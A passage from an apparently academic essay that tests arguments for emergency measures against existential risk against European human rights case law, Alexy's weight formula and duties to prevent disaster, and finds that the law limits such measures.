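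Ireland still won, because its derogation was valid. The Court defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. *Lawless v Ireland (No 3)* lists a secret army on Irish territory among the facts that met this definition. The French version of the judgment, which *Lawless v Ireland (No 3)* on lawpluralism.unimib.it treats as authoritative, also requires the danger to be imminent.

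Judge Maridakis wrote in *Individual Opinion of Mr. G. Maridakis* (1961) that a state in a life-and-death struggle cannot be expected to do without special measures, because the safety of the state is the supreme law. If "humanity" replaced "the state", this would be close to a literal reading of maxipok. His colleagues relied on narrower grounds, examining whether the ordinary courts had failed to contain the violence and whether Ireland had provided safeguards, including a commission that reviewed detentions.

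Six years later, army officers seized power in Greece, cancelled an election and suspended parts of the constitution. According to the European Commission of Human Rights' *The Greek Case*, they claimed to be responding to a Communist threat, a constitutional crisis and a breakdown of public order. At the time, the Commission examined complaints before they reached the Court. It studied documents and heard witnesses on each claim, and found no emergency that justified the derogation. The Council of Europe's *Resolution DH (70) 1* (1970) confirmed that Greece had violated the Convention. The regime had already renounced the Convention by then, and it stayed in power until 1974.

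Judges rarely reject a government's claim that an emergency exists. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) explains that they usually defer to national authorities on this question, since those authorities are closer to events. One of its two examples of a rejected emergency is *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), in which Armenia failed to show that protests after an election threatened the life of the nation.

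### A real emergency and an unlawful response

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom was the only state to derogate from the Convention because of al-Qaeda. A new law allowed ministers to detain foreigners whom they suspected of terrorism but could not deport because their home countries might torture them. Some spent more than three years in detention without charge. The leading judgment on their treatment is *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2009.

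The Court rejected the British government's argument that the right to liberty already allows a balance between a suspect's freedom and public safety. The Convention contains a complete list of grounds for detention, and a government cannot add to it by appealing to the public interest. A state therefore cannot lawfully detain anyone on the basis of d × N, however large the product, unless it has validly derogated from that right.

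The Court did accept that there was an emergency. Al-Qaeda had not attacked Britain when the government derogated, but it might have at any moment, and the judges held that a state need not "wait for disaster to strike". They thus rejected the stricter view of Lord Hoffmann, who had dissented when Britain's highest court heard the case. He thought an emergency must threaten the country's institutions of government or its existence as a civil community, and that even a terrible loss of life might not do that.

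Yet both courts found the detentions disproportionate. Some British citizens also posed a threat, but the law left them at liberty, so detaining only foreigners was discriminatory and did not properly deal with the danger. In 2005 Parliament replaced the scheme with "control orders", which restricted the movements of suspects of any nationality. Because the judgment relies so heavily on the finding of discrimination, it leaves open whether the Court would have accepted detaining both citizens and foreigners.

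### Lockdowns before the judges

Ten European states derogated from the Convention early in the COVID-19 pandemic, while most, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, relied on the limits on rights that it ordinarily allows. Romania was one of the ten, and in *Terheş v. Romania* (2021) a man complained that its 52-day lockdown had deprived him of his liberty. The Court dismissed his case because he could leave home for various reasons and the authorities did not watch him individually. He had not complained about his freedom of movement, so the judges did not review the derogation.

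National courts looked more closely at the difference between limiting a right and suspending it. In July 2021 Spain's Constitutional Court ruled by six votes to five that the previous year's lockdown had in effect suspended freedom of movement, and that the government should therefore have declared a stronger kind of emergency, which needs parliament's approval in advance. Four months later, Germany's Constitutional Court upheld night-time curfews as ordinary limits on rights. It noted that they applied for a short time and only where infections were high, and allowed legislators to act on a reasonable assessment when the science was uncertain.

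Compulsory vaccination can also be an ordinary limit on rights. In *Vavřička v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights let the state fine parents who refused routine childhood vaccines and exclude their children from nursery school. It noted that Czech law did not allow children to be vaccinated by force. The judgment therefore gives little support to the forced vaccinations that some health workers carried out against smallpox.

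A blanket ban is harder to defend. In 2022 a panel of the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had breached freedom of assembly by prohibiting public gatherings for about two and a half months. The Court's Grand Chamber set that ruling aside in 2023 because the trade union that complained had not first used the remedies available in Switzerland, so it did not decide whether the ban had breached that freedom.

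### Four steps and a formula

Many courts decide whether a restriction is proportionate in four steps, although the Strasbourg court often runs them together. The illustrative surveillance programme shows how they work:

1. The measure must have a legitimate aim. Preventing mass death clearly qualifies.
2. It must be suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve the aim. The government would need some evidence that surveillance lowers the risk.
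3. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Better vaccines and safer laboratories might achieve much of the same protection.
4. The benefit must justify the harm to the right. Lawyers call this balancing, or proportionality in the strict sense.

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy expressed the last step as a "weight formula". Each side of the balance has three factors: how serious the interference with a right, or the harm from leaving it alone, would be (I); how important the principle is in the abstract (W); and how reliable the premises are (R). The weight of the danger relative to the right is:

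(I × W × R for the danger) / (I × W × R for the right)

Alexy scores seriousness as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for grave. Reliability is 1 if the premises are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are speculative. If the two principles have equal abstract weight (W), W cancels. A grave danger based on speculative premises then scores 4 × 1/4 = 1, and a grave and certain restriction of a right scores 4 × 1 = 4. The danger's weight relative to the restriction is 1/4, so the right prevails.

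The next table repeats the calculation for other restrictions, all of them certain. If the result is above 1, the danger outweighs the restriction. If it is exactly 1, the two weigh the same and the legislature may choose between them.

| Premises about a grave danger | Light restriction | Moderate restriction | Grave restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Plausible | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
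| Speculative | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Alexy's formula gives no danger a score above 4 for seriousness, so raising the number of future lives from 10^16 to 10^52 changes nothing in the table. In the seven-step argument, the same increase makes the required cut in risk 10^36 times smaller. Under the formula, even certain extinction can only equal a grave restriction in weight, which leaves the legislature free to decide whether to impose the restriction.

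The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that judges have no rational standards for weighing values against each other, so they do it arbitrarily or by unexamined habit. Alexy answers that judges can give reasons for their grades, and that the numbers only make the structure of those reasons clear. In one of his examples, health warnings on cigarettes are a light restriction on tobacco companies, while the danger from smoking is grave. Most people would accept both grades, but they give the danger from smoking the top score, so human extinction can score no higher.

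Alexy also describes a finer scale with nine grades, each twice the one below, from 1 to 256. Suppose extinction scores 256 and detention scores 64, the lowest of the three grades for serious interferences. If the premises about the danger are speculative, they carry a weight of 1/4, so the danger scores 256 × 1/4 = 64 and ties with detention. On the coarser scale, the right easily outweighed the danger. The verdict therefore depends on how many grades the judge uses.

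The floor on reliability causes a different problem, because a one-in-a-billion danger counts for 1/4, the same as a much likelier danger that nobody can prove, and could tie with a light restriction. Judges would have to reject such claims earlier, by finding the measure unsuitable or unnecessary. So the formula keeps large numbers from dominating only by ignoring what may be a real difference between a disaster that kills thousands and one that kills everyone.

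### Where numbers do not count

Balancing doesn't apply to absolute rights. In 2002 Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt and collected a ransom. Police arrested him and, believing the boy might still be alive, threatened him with severe pain unless he revealed where the boy was. He told them, but he had already killed the boy. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that the threat was inhuman treatment, and that the prohibition on such treatment applies even when somebody's life is at risk or an emergency threatens the life of the nation. The Court accepted that the officers had tried to save a child, but this affected only their punishment, which it considered too light.

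Four years earlier, in 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled on a case with far more lives at stake. It struck down a power in the Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner if terrorists were about to use it as a weapon. The judges held that killing innocent passengers and crew to save people on the ground would treat those on board as mere objects and violate their human dignity, even if they would probably die within minutes anyway. The judges also doubted that a minister could know in time exactly what was happening on board. But they did not think that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would violate human dignity, which fits the philosophical view that attackers are liable to defensive force.

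This ruling left a possible exception open. The judges said they did not have to decide whether citizens must sacrifice their lives if only that can save the whole constitutional order from destruction, because a hijacked plane does not pose that kind of threat. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found their use generally contrary to the law of war, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Neither court endorsed an exception, but a government facing extinction would probably cite both.

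A threshold deontologist can set a number of lives above which breaking a right is justified. *Gäfgen* sets no such threshold for torture, so torture would be unlawful even if it were meant to save 10^16 future people.

### The duty to prevent disaster

States also violate rights by doing too little. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people in the slum below. Experts had warned the authorities about the danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Strasbourg court held that the state had violated the right to life by failing to act.

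The Court extended this kind of duty to a slower danger in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of more than 2,000 older women. The Court found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, which includes protection from serious effects of climate change on people's lives and health. Switzerland had not set an adequate limit on its total future emissions and had missed its earlier targets. The Court left states little discretion about whether to protect the climate, though they have considerable discretion in choosing their methods.

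They also discussed future generations, who will bear a growing burden and have no vote today, but said that states owe their legal obligations under the Convention to people now alive. The case therefore doesn't bring 10^16 future lives into the legal balance, although protecting the living may also protect their descendants.

The International Court of Justice addressed the duties of states worldwide in its unanimous climate opinion of July 2025. It called climate change an existential threat and held that states have a duty under general international law to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A state that fails to take proper care, for instance by not regulating emissions from private companies, may have to stop the wrongful conduct and make reparation. The opinion is not binding, but it interprets binding law.

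This duty can cover unlikely disasters too. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a risk of significant harm across borders includes a low probability of disastrous harm. A state that hosts experiments with dangerous pathogens could therefore have a duty to regulate them even if an accident is unlikely. That supports part of Bostrom's complaint about states that refuse to control lethal technologies, but it doesn't give other states a right to attack those states.

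A duty to prevent harm also does not cancel the rights of the people a government wants to restrain. ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009) reports that the Strasbourg court awarded detainees much less compensation than usual in view of Britain's good faith and its duty to protect its population from al-Qaeda, but did not accept that these made the detentions lawful.

### An emergency that lasts for centuries

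Emergency law fits a sudden attack better than a danger that continues for generations. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, it is about one in 450 per year. A government that renewed its emergency powers annually would have the same argument in the hundredth year as in the first, so the suspension of rights would become permanent.

European law does not clearly prevent this. The European Court of Human Rights' *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) describes derogation as temporary, but the Court has never required the emergency itself to be temporary, and it accepted the one in Northern Ireland for many years. The Court does apply the test of necessity more strictly as a danger declines, which protects people after a failed coup but not if the danger stays the same. The UN Human Rights Committee is clearer and insists that a state's main aim must be to restore normal life.

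In 1997 the International Court of Justice said that a peril can be imminent "however far off it might be" if it is certain and inevitable. The case arose because Hungary had stopped work on a dam project on the Danube in 1989, claiming that it would cause an ecological disaster. Hungary lost because the damage it feared was too uncertain. The dispute was about a treaty between states, not human rights. But on the same reasoning, the asteroid in Mittiga's example might be an imminent peril if it were certain to hit the Earth, while a 20% risk per century would not be.

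Governments can also use emergency powers on problems other than the one that prompted them. France declared an emergency after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, shortly before a climate summit in the city. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15*, the government used those powers to confine two men to their homes because it suspected they would take part in violent protests. In *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), the Court found the order justified against one man but not the other.

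It makes more sense to treat a danger that lasts for centuries as a normal condition and rely on the ordinary limits the law allows on rights. Safety rules for laboratories would easily qualify. A ban on the largest AI training runs might too, because the European Convention lets states control the use of property in the general interest. Human rights law is more permissive here than public reason, since judges ask whether the legislature's assessment was reasonable and don't require every reasonable citizen to accept it. Airstrikes on foreign data centres would also have to comply with the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A treaty among some states cannot take that protection away from others.

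Surveillance could be lawful within limits. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Strasbourg court allowed states to intercept communications in bulk, provided that an independent body authorises the interception and safeguards apply at every stage. But in 2008 it had ruled that Britain could not indefinitely keep the DNA of people it had never convicted. A "freedom tag" that recorded everybody's conversations at home would be very unlikely to pass the test of necessity, because it would be far more intrusive than either practice and nobody has shown that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

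A suspect with a 1% chance of planning to destroy a city has stronger protection. Without a derogation, the police could hold him only on reasonable suspicion and only to bring him promptly before a judge. Even during a valid derogation, according to the European Court of Human Rights, detention requires at least reasonable suspicion. "Unreliable indicators" that are wrong 99 times out of 100 would not meet that standard. The police could still watch him, search his home with a warrant and keep him away from dangerous materials while they looked for better evidence.
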